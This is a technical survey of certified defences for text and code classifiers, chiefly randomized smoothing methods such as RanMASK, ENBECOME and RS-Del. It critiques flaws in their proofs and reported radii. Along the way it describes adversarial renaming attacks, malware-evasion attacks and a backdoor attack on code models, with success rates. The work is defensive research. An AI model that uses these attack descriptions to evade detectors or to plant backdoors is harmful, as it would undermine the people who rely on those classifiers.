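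RanMASK, introduced in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), replaces randomly chosen words with the mask token used to train BERT-like models. Its certificate covers any change to up to d words, including misspellings, so the defender does not need to know the attacker's list of synonyms. *Text-CRS* (2023) extends the approach to several types of edit in one framework.

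RanMASK hides words individually, which would work badly for renaming. Suppose a program has 100 tokens, RanMASK keeps ten of them, and a renamed variable occurs ten times. The chance of keeping at least one of these occurrences is 67%, so the method can't certify even this renaming. Hiding all occurrences of an identifier together, and keeping one of seven identifiers, reduces the chance to 14%.

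Zeng and colleagues measured RanMASK on English text, using RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, as the base model. They used 1,000 test examples from each dataset, 5,000 variants to certify each text and an α of 0.05, 50 times the value in the example above. They report the largest number of changed words for which the method certified at least half of the test texts. Texts that the smoothed classifier mislabelled count as failures. The best result was five words on news articles with four possible topics and two words on SST2 sentences.

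Hiding more words improved robustness but reduced accuracy, slightly on news and more on sentiment. On news articles, accuracy fell from 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden to 91.1% with 90% hidden. On SST2, it fell from 92.4% with 30% hidden to 81.4% with 80% hidden, and at 90% the model failed to learn the task. A news article contains many words that indicate its topic, but the sentiment of a review sentence may depend on a single word such as "love". Hiding names in a program is less drastic in one respect, because the operators, keywords and library calls remain visible.

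### The factor β in RanMASK

RanMASK's rule differs from the one above by a factor β, and certifies a label if

p − βD > 1/2.

Zeng and colleagues define β as the probability that the base model votes for the label on a variant of the original text, given that the variant shows at least one position the attacker changes. The bound p − D assumes that all such variants voted for the label before the attack. If some of them voted against it, the attack has fewer votes to take away. Setting β to 1 gives the bound of Levine and Feizi, as the 2021 preprint of the RanMASK paper notes.

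The theorem holds if β is right for the positions that the attacker chooses. A certificate therefore needs an upper bound on β over every possible choice, and Zeng and colleagues do not compute one. They average β over randomly chosen positions, although an attacker does not choose positions at random, and observe that the average is very close to p. They then set β equal to the observed share of votes, with no allowance for sampling error.

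A small example shows how this can produce a false certificate. Suppose that a function has seven names, each variant keeps one, and the base model votes "defective" on five variants and "not defective" on two. For two renamings, D is 2/7. With β equal to p, the rule gives

5/7 − (5/7 × 2/7) = 0.51,

so it certifies two renamings. But an attacker can choose two of the five names that produced "defective" votes. If the new names change both votes, only three "defective" votes remain and the label changes. The true β for these two names is 1, and the safe rule gives 5/7 − 2/7 = 0.43 and refuses the certificate. This failure does not come from unlucky sampling, so α does not account for it.

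The idea behind β can be used soundly when every vote can be counted. Suppose each variant keeps three of the seven names, so there are 35 variants, and 32 of them vote for the label. Each name appears in 15 variants. Subtracting 15 from 32 leaves 17 votes, one short of a majority. But if every name appears in at least one of the three dissenting variants, renaming one name can remove at most 14 votes for the label. At least 18 remain, so the certificate is valid.

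### An apparent error in the reported radii

The published results for RanMASK have another problem that does not depend on β. The last column below gives the largest number of changed words that the bound could certify for a news article of average length (43 words) if every variant received the same label.

| Words hidden (%) | Accuracy (%) | Reported radius for half of the articles | Largest radius the bound allows |
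|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 95.7 | 2 | 1 |
| 80 | 92.0 | 3 | 2 |
| 90 | 91.1 | 5 | 6 |
| 95 | 85.8 | 5 | 12 |

The first row cannot be right, whatever the articles' length. If a method hides 40% of the words, about 60% of the variants show any given word, so changing that word could affect a majority of the votes. The SST2 results have the same problem, since the reported radius is one word when the method hides only 20%, 30% or 40% of the words.

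The certification procedure printed in the paper would explain the difference. It increases the number of changed words until the test fails, then returns the number that failed instead of the last one that passed. If the experiments used this procedure, all the reported radii are one too high, and the main results become four words for news and one for SST2. Anyone who adapts RanMASK to code should correct this step and replace the estimate of β.

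### Accuracy under attack can mislead

Zeng and colleagues also attacked their smoothed classifiers and compared them with SAFER. The following table shows results on news articles for TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with close neighbours from a set of word embeddings. It uses the classifier's scores to choose which word to change. The classifier can calculate these scores by counting votes or by averaging the base model's raw outputs over all the variants.

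| Method | Accuracy under attack, counting votes (%) | Accuracy under attack, averaging outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6 | 26.1 |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 51.9 | 47.3 |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 68.6 | 13.2 |

Hiding 5% of the words appears to work better than hiding 90% when the classifier counts votes, although the certificate for 5% covers no changes at all. Zeng and colleagues explain that the votes at 5% are nearly unanimous, so changing one word rarely alters the count and the attack can't identify which changes bring it closer to success. Averaging the outputs instead reveals the small effect of each change, and the apparent robustness disappears. The comparison also favours SAFER because SAFER used the same synonym table as TextFooler.

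A greedy search over renamings would have the same difficulty with a smoothed code model, because renaming any one identifier may leave the vote unchanged.

### Smoothing for language models since 2024

Recent methods try to give the base model a more natural input than text full of masks. SelfDenoise (Ji et al., 2024) uses a large language model to fill in the hidden words before it classifies the text. The derivation of D still holds because the language model fills the gaps from the visible words alone, so two texts that look the same after masking have the same chance of each completion. One can treat the filling and the classification together as the base model.

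Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) take this further in *CluCERT*, which first appeared in December 2025. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words by importance and removes the less important ones.
2. The method hides random words from the shortened text and replaces them with synonyms, mainly from the dictionary WordNet.
3. It groups the resulting texts by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
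4. The remaining texts vote, and the certificate uses D multiplied by a factor γ.

The following average certified radii are for ChatGPT-3.5, an old model, with 1,000 variants per text and an α of 0.05. GSM8K contains math word problems. All the methods were applied to the shortened texts.

| Method | SST2 | News articles | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
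| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, largely because it does not use a language model to get replacement words. But there are several reasons to doubt that its radii are valid certificates. Wang, Jin and colleagues define γ as a worst case in their proof but then set it equal to p, assuming that the model's vote is roughly independent of whether a changed word is visible. This is the same gap as with β.

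Using synonyms creates a further gap. The proof assumes that two texts produce the same variant whenever the changed words are hidden, but the method uses the hidden word itself to look up a synonym. If an attacker has changed that word, the method may insert a different synonym, and the variants can differ even though no changed word is visible.

Grouping also affects the calculation, because D limits the share of all variants that a change can affect, but CluCERT counts votes only in the largest group. If it discards half the variants, the affected ones could make up twice as large a share of the rest. Finally, the radius refers to words in the shortened text. Changing one word in the full text might lead the language model to keep different words, which could count as several changes.

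Attack experiments support CluCERT as a practical defence, although they cannot fill the gaps in the proof. Attacks succeeded less often against CluCERT than against RanMASK or SelfDenoise on both datasets that Wang, Jin and colleagues attacked. On SST2, for example, the attack TextBugger succeeded against 41.3% of the texts with CluCERT and 52.3% with RanMASK. These attacks used Vicuna, a different language model.

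Some evidence suggests that certificates of this kind fail in practice. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested RanMASK and SelfDenoise on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks. On SST2, ordinary attacks found a counterexample within the certified radius for more than 30% of the certificates. The paper attributes these failures to the router, because changing a word can send tokens to different networks, so the certificate no longer refers to one fixed function.

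The derivation of D does not support this explanation. It requires only that the base model gives the same output whenever it sees the same text. A router that depends only on the text is part of the base model. A router could violate the requirement only if its choices also depended on something else, such as other texts processed at the same time. The estimate of β and the apparent error of one in RanMASK's procedure are more likely to produce false certificates. Attacking the base model instead of the vote would also produce apparent violations, since the certificate does not cover the base model.

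CertMoE adds a second test that requires the router's choices to stay within a certified pool of networks. This reduced the violation rate to zero, but any extra condition makes a method more conservative and can remove false certificates without addressing their cause. For a code model, the safer correction is to use p − D with no estimated factor, which gives smaller radii but keeps the proof valid for any base model.

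## Randomized smoothing tested on source code

Han and colleagues apply randomized smoothing to programs with a method called ENBECOME. It needs no retraining and no access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it with a model that runs on someone else's server. They report measurements in which attacks succeed far less often against models that use it. They also claim that an attacker must rename a certain number of identifiers before the label can change, but their proof of this contains errors.

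### How ENBECOME labels a program

For each program, ENBECOME makes 100 copies. In each copy, it picks about 90% of the identifiers at random and edits their characters. An edit inserts, replaces or deletes one random character, so a parameter called `env` might become `enQ` after a replacement or `nv` after a deletion. The perturbation rate, η, sets roughly how many edits a name gets per character, so a ten-character name gets about three at η = 0.3 and about ten at η = 1. The model then labels each copy, and ENBECOME chooses the final label by vote.

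Randomized smoothing relies on the idea that a harmful new name often works only in its exact form. Han and colleagues edited copies of programs that attacks had already modified, and found that the model labelled most of the copies correctly. The copies don't have to be valid programs, because nobody runs them. For example, deleting the last character of both `i1` and `i2` gives two variables the same name.

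### Fewer attacks succeed

The main experiments used CodeBERT for defect detection and clone detection, with three attacks. MHM proposes random renamings and tends to keep those that push the model towards an error. ALERT combines a greedy search with a genetic algorithm to find names that seem natural. CODA, from *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023), takes new names from reference programs, guided by their similarity in meaning to the old ones, and calls the model only to check whether the attack has worked. CODA also changes the program's structure, and no certificate for renaming covers those changes.

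Han and colleagues compared ENBECOME with RoPGen and SPACE, two defences that retrain the model. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of attacked programs on which the attack makes the model err.

| Task and attack | No defence | RoPGen | SPACE | ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, MHM | 36.12 | 20.50 | 23.40 | 8.80 |
| Defect detection, ALERT | 46.80 | 21.47 | 29.85 | 8.74 |
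| Defect detection, CODA | 44.39 | 23.34 | 28.64 | 11.70 |
| Defect detection, average | 42.43 | 21.77 | 27.29 | 9.74 |
| Clone detection, MHM | 8.71 | 2.19 | 5.76 | 0.95 |
| Clone detection, ALERT | 17.73 | 3.92 | 10.64 | 1.36 |
| Clone detection, CODA | 38.10 | 10.51 | 21.03 | 1.68 |
| Clone detection, average | 21.51 | 5.54 | 12.47 | 1.33 |

The paper prints 3.52 as RoPGen's average for clone detection, but the three rates above it average 5.54.

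ENBECOME hardly affected accuracy on unchanged programs. Accuracy stayed at 96.72% for clone detection. For defect detection, the paper's table shows a rise from 61.86% to 62.15%, but its abstract reports a drop of 0.29%. RoPGen and SPACE did slightly better on defect detection, at 63.40% and 64.23%.

The success rates must cover only programs that the model labelled correctly before the attack. Otherwise the 38% of functions that CodeBERT already gets wrong would count as successes, and MHM's rate could hardly be as low as 36%. On this reading, CodeBERT's accuracy under attack rises from about 36% to 56% for defect detection and from about 76% to 95% for clone detection.

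Han and colleagues define the rate over a prepared set of adversarial programs. If the attacks that produced this set targeted only CodeBERT, an attacker who targets the vote might succeed more often.

### Other models and data

Han and colleagues tested whether the method generalises by running ALERT against five models on defect detection. GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 are pre-trained networks of the same generation as CodeBERT, while StarCoder and CodeLlama are large language models for code. All figures except the radius are percentages.

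| Model | Accuracy, undefended | Attack success, undefended | Accuracy with ENBECOME | Attack success with ENBECOME | Reported mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.31 | 79.11 | 63.10 | 25.46 | 1.43 |
| CodeBERT | 61.86 | 46.80 | 62.15 | 8.74 | 1.85 |
| CodeT5 | 64.20 | 77.88 | 63.61 | 13.32 | 1.61 |
| StarCoder | 50.14 | 86.54 | 49.01 | 30.04 | 1.74 |
| CodeLlama | 48.16 | 68.74 | 45.75 | 28.65 | 1.02 |

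The attack success rate fell by more than half for every model. But StarCoder and CodeLlama did no better than chance on this two-label task even before any attack. Their results show that ENBECOME can stabilise a large model's answers, but not that it can protect one that does the task well.

The method also reduced attack success on two other datasets. On OJ, where the model must recognise what a program does, attack success fell from 32.10% to 1.93%, with an accuracy of 96.72%. On CodeChef, where the model predicts whether a submitted program will run correctly, give a wrong answer, exceed the time limit or crash, attack success fell from 81.53% to 17.12%, but accuracy fell by 4.26 points.

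ENBECOME was less effective against a backdoor attack, in which an attacker trains the model to err whenever a particular pattern appears in the code. It lowered the success rate of the BadCode backdoor from over 96% to 9.30% in clone detection, but only from 91.55% to 42.31% in defect detection.

### How much noise and how many copies

Two further experiments varied the number of copies and the perturbation rate on 1,000 defect-detection samples attacked with ALERT. Using more copies did not reduce attack success, which was 8.8% with 100 copies and 8.9% with both 1,000 and 10,000. The perturbation rate made little difference unless it was zero.

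| Perturbation rate η | Accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.1 | 47.0 |
| 0.3 | 63.1 | 10.2 |
| 0.6 | 63.1 | 9.4 |
| 1.0 | 62.9 | 9.1 |

CodeBERT lost only 1.2 points of accuracy even when there were as many edits as characters. Its accuracy on this task apparently depends very little on names, although names can still lead it to wrong predictions.

### Running time

On defect detection, ENBECOME took 0.724 seconds to classify each function, about 50 to 70 times as long as SPACE (0.015 seconds) and RoPGen (0.010 seconds). On clone detection, it took 1.535 seconds, compared with 0.016 for SPACE and 0.014 for RoPGen.

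RoPGen takes about 39 hours to train for defect detection, while SPACE takes 37 minutes. Han and colleagues give ENBECOME's preparation time as 1,328 seconds, but this covers generating the edited copies for a test set of 1,000 functions, so a developer would have to repeat this step for every new batch. With classification included, ENBECOME takes about two seconds per function. At that rate, its total running time would exceed SPACE's after about 1,100 functions and RoPGen's after about 69,000.

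### The reported radii

The certificate counts renamed identifiers. Let D be, as in the method that hides names, the probability that a copy shows at least one renamed identifier in unedited form. Let p₋ and p₊ be a lower and an upper confidence bound on the share of votes for the label. ENBECOME certifies r renamings if

p₋ − D × p₊ > 1/2.

The paper writes β for what is called D here, which is easily confused with the β in RanMASK.

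For defect detection with CodeBERT, Han and colleagues report a mean certified radius of 1.63 identifiers, in functions that had 6.55 identifiers on average. For clone detection, the mean radius was 2.39 out of an average of 8.20. They also divide each program's radius by its number of identifiers and average the results, which gives 29% for defect detection and 31% for clone detection.

These figures are uncertain even if the proof is right. In the comparison of five models, the same CodeBERT with the same accuracy has a mean radius of 1.85 and a normalised radius of 22%, so one figure is higher than before and the other is lower. The paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures.

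The radii may also be one too high, because ENBECOME's procedure, like RanMASK's, returns the first r that fails the test. The explanation next to the procedure accordingly guarantees a constant label for fewer than r renamings, but the abstract describes changing up to 1.63 identifiers as provably ineffective. If the published averages come from this procedure, the average number of renamings certified could be as low as 0.63 for defect detection and 1.39 for clone detection.

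### Edited names still carry information

The following examination of the proof is this reference's own. It identifies three errors, of which the first is the most serious.

The proof compares the original program x with a renamed version z, leaving the same randomly chosen names unedited in both. If none of the renamed identifiers are among those names, the proof treats the two copies as identical. They are identical if the method replaces every other name with one neutral token, but not if it edits only a few characters, because an edited `nbits` still looks like `nbits` and an edited `CPUArchState` still looks like `CPUArchState`.

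The paper describes the edits when it explains how to make the copies, but its proof uses masked identifiers. The meaning of k also changes, from the number of identifiers the method perturbs to the number it keeps. Only the second meaning fits the reported radii. If k were 90% of the identifiers, almost every function would fail the test at a single renaming, and the mean radius could not exceed one.

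The certificate can be far wrong. Suppose, for example, that a function has seven identifiers, each copy keeps one name, η is 0.3, and the base model outputs "defective" whenever the first parameter's name has fewer than eight characters.

1. The first parameter is `nbits`. It has five characters and gets at most two edits, so its edited forms have at most seven. All 100 copies vote "defective".
2. With α = 0.001, the lower bound p₋ is 0.933 and p₊ is almost exactly 1. For one renaming D is 1/7, so the test gives 0.79 and ENBECOME certifies the label.
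3. The attacker renames `nbits` to `CPUArchState`. This name has 12 characters and gets at most four edits, so its edited forms have at least eight. All 100 copies now vote "not defective".

One renaming has reversed every vote, although the test would have certified robustness to up to three. No trained model is this simple, but the certificate is supposed to hold for any base model, and the proof uses no property of CodeBERT that rules out this behaviour. Real models can also recognise damaged names, since three random edits leave much of a long name such as `av_fft_init` legible and may leave some of its tokens intact.

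### The radius ignores the amount of noise

The formula for the radius does not include the perturbation rate, η. At η = 0, all 100 copies are identical to the original program, so a deterministic model gives 100 identical votes. The formula would then assign the largest possible radius to every correctly labelled program. For a function with seven identifiers and one kept name, it would certify three renamings.

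But at η = 0 the smoothed classifier is simply CodeBERT, and Han and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 47.0% for it.

Reducing the noise makes the votes more unanimous, so the formula gives a larger radius even as the measured protection disappears. A valid formula would need a D that grows as η shrinks and reaches 1 when there is no noise.

### A product that is not an upper bound

The third error would remain even if ENBECOME hid names completely. Limiting how many votes an attacker can remove requires an upper bound on the probability that a copy both votes for the label and shows a renamed identifier. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) bounds this probability by D, since two events can't occur together more often than either occurs alone.

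Han and colleagues instead bound the probability of both events by the product of their separate probabilities. This bound holds if the events are independent or if one makes the other less likely, but not in general. On a die roll, for example, the probability of a six is 1/6 and that of an even number is 1/2. Their product is 1/12, but the probability that a roll is both even and a six is 1/6.

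With exact vote shares, the paper's rule is the same as RanMASK's with β set equal to p, so the small function used above against RanMASK is a counterexample to it too. Five of that function's seven one-name copies vote for the right label, and an attacker renames two of those five names. The paper's rule subtracts the product 5/7 × 2/7, or about 0.20, from 5/7. But both affected copies voted for the right label, so the true joint probability is 2/7, or about 0.29. The paper's rule therefore gives 0.51 and certifies two renamings, although the right label would keep only 3/7 of the votes. The valid rule subtracts D itself, which is 2/7 here, and does not certify them.

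With 100 sampled copies, the model would label about 71 correctly, and the confidence bounds would be too wide for ENBECOME to certify even one renaming. With 100,000 copies, ENBECOME would almost certainly issue the false certificate for two renamings. Extra samples normally make a certificate stronger without making it less reliable, but here they narrow the wide bounds that had kept the error from producing a false certificate.

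When one of seven names is kept, the paper's rule and the valid rule give the same radius for almost every possible count out of 100 votes, so the product step probably changed few of the published radii. But the problem with edited names affects every radius above zero.

### What would restore the guarantee

The fall in attack success was measured for three attacks and the stated models, so it does not depend on the proof, and it makes ENBECOME a promising defence. The radii are not valid guarantees, but some of the labels in question may still be safe from attack. Finding out how many would require certifying the labels again by a sound method.

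The repair requires few changes:

- Hide the selected names completely instead of editing them. Replacing all of them with the same token would also hide which occurrences belong to the same variable. Placeholders numbered in order of first appearance, such as `VAR1` and `VAR2`, would preserve this information, and renaming would not affect the numbering.
- Certify r renamings only if p₋ − D is greater than 1/2. This test doesn't need the upper bound p₊, which has its own chance of being wrong.
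- Return the last r that passes the test, not the first that fails.
- When the true label is unknown, choose the label with one sample of copies and certify it with another. Han and colleagues could use a single sample in their evaluation because they certified only the known correct label.

Hiding names could also make the method faster. Random edits produce a different text almost every time, so nearly every copy needs its own run. If each variant keeps one name instead, the function with seven identifiers needs only the seven runs described earlier. A unanimous vote then certifies three renamings, the most that ENBECOME's formula can certify for this function with 100 copies.

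How much hiding names would reduce accuracy is unknown. The small loss at η = 1 suggests that CodeBERT could detect defects almost as well with hidden names. But it was trained on programs with meaningful names, and placeholders may reduce its accuracy more than misspellings do. Levine and Feizi avoided this problem by training their image classifier on images with the same number of visible pixels as in testing. With 45 of 784 pixels visible, it reached an accuracy of about 97% on handwritten digits, and they could certify at least half of the test images against changes to any eight pixels. With five visible pixels, accuracy was about 32%. A code model might likewise need training on programs with hidden names, and ENBECOME would then lose the advantage of needing no such training.

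Another option is to keep the character edits and certify robustness only to small misspellings. Two names that differ in one or two characters often produce the same edited forms, so one could calculate how much such a misspelling can change the vote. This certificate would cover renaming `nbits` to `nbit`, but not to `CPUArchState`.

### Replies, rivals and successors

Han and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction or revised proof as of early October 2026. In their discussion of threats to validity, they mention that the radius relies on theoretical approximations that may cause minor inaccuracies. They then cite the method's accuracy in practice, which has no bearing on whether a certificate is valid.

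No later work appears to have certified a source-code classifier against renaming, but two recent projects take other approaches to the problem. The first, *UNICODE* (2025), defends code models by normalising programs. Normalisation gives as complete a guarantee as hiding every identifier if it turns every consistently renamed version of a program into the same text. But if the replacement names depend in any way on the original ones, two versions may still reach the model as different texts, and the defence needs its own proof.

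The second, Priami (2026), in *GenOS*, offers certificates for systems that write code. Such a system interprets a prompt, generates a program, tests it and decides whether to accept it. Because the output is random, the certificate limits how much the probability of any final outcome can change when one prompt replaces another with the same meaning. The limit is the initial difference between the two prompts plus a "defect" for each stage, which is the largest difference the stage can produce from equivalent inputs.

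Unlike the product in ENBECOME's proof, this sum does not assume that events are independent. But the defects are hard to measure. Priami gives a formula for the number of samples needed to estimate them, but it covers only the pairs of inputs that someone has tested, while a defect is a maximum over all equivalent pairs. To test whether any of 7,000 single renamings in a program changes the chance that a system accepts its own output, with an error of at most five percentage points and 99.9% confidence, the formula requires about 14,300 runs for each version, or 100 million in total.

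Priami tested the theory on a small example with six sorting programs, 121 inputs and distributions that he could calculate exactly. He also checked the mathematical rules in 20,000 random trials and found no violations. He presents stability under rewording as a property to measure in each system and does not claim that any language model has it.

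## Certificates against insertions and deletions

A certificate that counts renamed identifiers covers only programs that differ from the original only in their names. If an attacker inserts `if (0) { x = 1; }` into a function that has a variable `x`, the function behaves as before because the assignment never runs, but no renaming could produce the new program. Hiding names at random does not help, because the new brackets and operators remain visible in every variant and could change every vote. Swapping two independent statements causes the same problem. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used eight transformations, of which only three were renamings.

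ARC certifies recurrent networks against insertions and deletions, but only those that its specification lists. Another approach covers every edit, up to a maximum number. It relies on edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions of single elements that turn one sequence into another. The elements can be bytes, characters, words or tokens. For example, `return n;` and `return n + 0;` are two token insertions apart.

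### Why random deletion covers all three kinds of edit

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) applies randomized smoothing to edit distance. It makes each variant of the input by deleting each element independently with probability p and closing the gaps. A base model trained on sequences shortened in this way labels each variant, and RS-Del returns the majority label.

RS-Del only deletes elements, but its certificate also covers insertions and substitutions. The proof compares the original x with the attacker's version z using their longest common subsequence c, the longest sequence you can get from both x and z by deleting elements. For the two return statements above, c is `return n;`. Let a be the number of elements of x outside c, and b the number of elements of z outside c.

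1. Consider only the variants that have lost every element outside c. The chance of this is pᵃ for x and pᵇ for z.
2. In both cases, what remains is c with some of its own elements randomly deleted. The base model therefore sees the same mixture of texts and votes for each label equally often.
3. Let μ be the label's share of all votes for x. The other variants of x can supply at most 1 − pᵃ of this share, so the variants in step 1 supply at least μ − 1 + pᵃ.
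4. These variants are pᵇ⁻ᵃ times as likely for z as for x. The label's share of the votes for z is therefore at least

   pᵇ⁻ᵃ × (μ − 1 + pᵃ).

An insertion adds one to b, a deletion adds one to a, and a substitution adds one to both. In the example, a is 0 and b is 2. If p is 0.9 and the label gets 93.3% of the votes on `return n;`, it keeps at least 0.81 × 93.3% = 75.6% after the change.

Substitutions do the most damage. For any mixture of up to r edits, the label's share is at least μ − 1 + pʳ. With two labels and a simple majority, this gives a certified radius of

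r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down,

where a lower confidence bound takes the place of μ. Suppose that 100 variants all receive the same label and α is 0.001, so the bound is 0.933. For p = 0.9 the formula gives 5.4, which certifies five edits. For p = 0.995 it gives 113.3, which certifies 113.

The radius is larger if the attacker can only insert or only delete:

| Deletion probability | Any edits | Insertions only | Deletions only |
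|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| 0.995 | 113 | 124 | 401 |

If the attacker only deletes elements, every variant of z is also a possible variant of x, so only votes that already went against the label can count against it.

The formula does not include the length of the input. Even if every vote went to the label and no sampling were needed, the radius for arbitrary edits could not exceed 6 at p = 0.9 or 138 at p = 0.995. Raising this limit requires deleting more of the input.

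### Certified malware detection

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware detection in Windows program binaries. The model read these as raw bytes, so the results are weak evidence about source code. The two datasets, Sleipnir2 and VTFeed, have about 70,000 and 278,000 files, and roughly half of each is malware. The base model was MalConv, a shallow convolutional network. RS-Del used 1,000 variants to label each file and 4,000 to certify it, with an α of 0.05.

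| Dataset and deletion probability | Accuracy (%) | Median certified radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2, no smoothing | 98.9 | – |
| Sleipnir2, 90% | 97.1 | 6 |
| Sleipnir2, 99% | 98.1 | 68 |
| Sleipnir2, 99.5% | 96.5 | 137 |
| Sleipnir2, 99.9% | 83.7 | 688 |
| VTFeed, no smoothing | 98.9 | – |
| VTFeed, 97% | 92.1 | 22 |
| VTFeed, 99% | 86.9 | 68 |

On Sleipnir2, with a deletion rate of 99.5%, certified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. Checking every file within that distance would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, the largest possible with 4,000 votes at this deletion rate, so the vote was almost unanimous for at least half of the files. That radius is only about 0.06% of a typical file.

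Accuracy fell slightly on Sleipnir2 at up to 99.5% deletion and fell more on VTFeed. The paper's text gives the loss on VTFeed as at most 7%, but its table shows a loss of 12 points at 99% deletion.

MalConv can apparently detect malware from one byte in 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that signs of malware may occur in many places in a file, or may survive deletion, as byte frequencies do. At 99.5% deletion, the 1,000 variants together also contain about 99% of the file, although the base model receives only a small part at a time.

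RS-Del can also favour one label. If 5% of the votes are enough to call a file malicious, an attacker has to remove far more votes to hide malware. At 99.5% deletion, this threshold raised the median radius from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and lowered it from 137 to 10 bytes for harmless files. Error rates hardly changed, because the researchers adjusted the base model to keep false alarms at 0.5%.

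### Attacks on the malware detector

Huang and colleagues ran five published attacks on 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. They used 97% deletion, for which the radius cannot exceed 22 bytes. HField and HDOS change parts of the file header that do not affect how the program runs. Disp moves pieces of code elsewhere and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing. Slack overwrites unused bytes, and GAMMA appends sections of harmless programs.

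The table gives attack success rates in per cent. For Disp, it shows the version that can use the model's gradients.

| Attack and median edit distance | Sleipnir2, undefended | Sleipnir2, RS-Del | VTFeed, undefended | VTFeed, RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField, 17 bytes | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| HDOS, 58 bytes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disp, 17.2 KB | 73.8 | 56.7 | 94.1 | 74.5 |
| Slack, 34.7 KB | 57.9 | 85.3 | 96.0 | 43.9 |
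| GAMMA, 2.1 MB | 99.2 | 54.1 | 76.2 | 100 |

The two attacks whose changes were small enough for a certificate to cover almost never fooled even the undefended detector. The attacks that worked changed at least 17 KB, more than 100 times the median certified radius at 99.5% deletion. RS-Del sometimes made these large attacks less successful, but in two cases it made them more successful.

This is a concern for code models because Disp changes binaries the way reordering and dead code change source programs. An attacker can make such rewrites as long as they like without changing what the program does.

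### Random deletion on text

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extend the method to more than two labels and apply it to English text, with words as elements and RoBERTa as the base model. With several labels, a label can win with less than half of the votes. CERT-ED therefore compares the label's share μ with the runner-up's share μ′, and its radius is

log(1 − (μ − μ′)/2) / log p, rounded down.

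A label with 40% of the votes and a runner-up with 20% thus has a radius of 1 at p = 0.9.

The results below are for the best of three deletion rates (80%, 90% and 95%).

| Task and average length | Undefended accuracy (%) | CERT-ED accuracy (%) | Median radius (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, 38 words | 94.8 | 93.3 | 2 |
| Film reviews, 231 words | 93.5 | 88.3 | 2 |
| Spam, 228 words | 98.0 | 97.8 | 6 |
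| Unreliable news (LUN), 270 words | 99.2 | 98.3 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews), 385 words | 94.2 | 92.1 | 8 |

Film reviews and spam messages have almost the same average length, but the median radius is three times as large for spam. The reason may be the same as with RanMASK: the sentiment of a review can depend on a single word, which most variants will have lost.

CERT-ED had higher accuracy than RanMASK on the four tasks with longer texts, and its median certificate covered more texts. It also resisted attacks that substitute words or characters better on all five tasks. RanMASK did better against Clare, an attack that can insert words, keeping 77.3% accuracy on news topics while CERT-ED kept 67.9%, although only CERT-ED's certificate covers insertions. This comparison understates CERT-ED's robustness because the attack had a ten-minute limit and CERT-ED runs faster, so Clare could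 try about twice as many texts against it.

A single deletion rate does not suit both short and long texts, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the rate depend on the text's length. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the rate. x and z then produce a shared variant with different probabilities, and the ratio between them depends on how many words the variant keeps. AdaptDel assumes that the label's votes come from the variants with the least favourable ratio. The resulting bound depends only on μ and the lengths of the two texts and their common subsequence, so AdaptDel can check every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions without listing the texts.

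Huang and colleagues report that AdaptDel raised the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude on four language tasks. In the CERT-ED results, each additional word of radius multiplies the number of covered texts by one million to ten million. If the AdaptDel counts are calculated in a similar way, 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five more words of radius.

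Length-dependent rates would also make sense for functions, which range from one line to hundreds.

### LipsLev: a limit on the effect of each edit

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* introduces LipsLev, a deterministic method for convolutional text classifiers that read one character at a time. LipsLev certifies the model itself and needs only one run per text.

It calculates a number G such that one edit can change the margin between two labels by at most G. The label is then safe for margin/G edits, rounded down. If the margin is 2.5 and G is 1, no two edits can change the label. G is the product of a limit for each layer:

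- **Embedding.** Inserting or deleting a character adds or removes one vector, and a substitution replaces one vector with another. The limit is the length of the longest vector or the greatest distance between any two, whichever is larger.
- **Convolution.** Each vector enters several neighbouring windows, with a different weight matrix for each position in the window. The limit is the sum of the sizes of these matrices. ReLU cannot increase a change.
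- **Output.** The network adds up the results for all positions and multiplies the total by the weights for each label. The limit is the size of the difference between two labels' weights.

An insertion also shifts every later character by one place. The shift itself has no effect, because the network applies the same filter at every position and adds up the results.

Networks trained in the ordinary way on SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences, were 86–89% accurate, but G was between 129 and 2,850 and LipsLev certified nothing. LipsLev therefore divides each layer by its limit during training, which keeps G at or below 1. This made certification possible but lowered accuracy to 63–67%.

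The experiments used networks with one convolutional layer. For each dataset, the table shows the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, one edit | Exhaustive, one edit | Certified, two edits | Under attack, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8 | 38.8 | 62.1 | 13.9 | 46.5 |
| Film-review sentences | 69.7 | 18.7 | 45.2 | 1.8 | 26.1 |
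| Fake news | 98.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| Whole film reviews | 74.6 | 31.4 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 59.8 |

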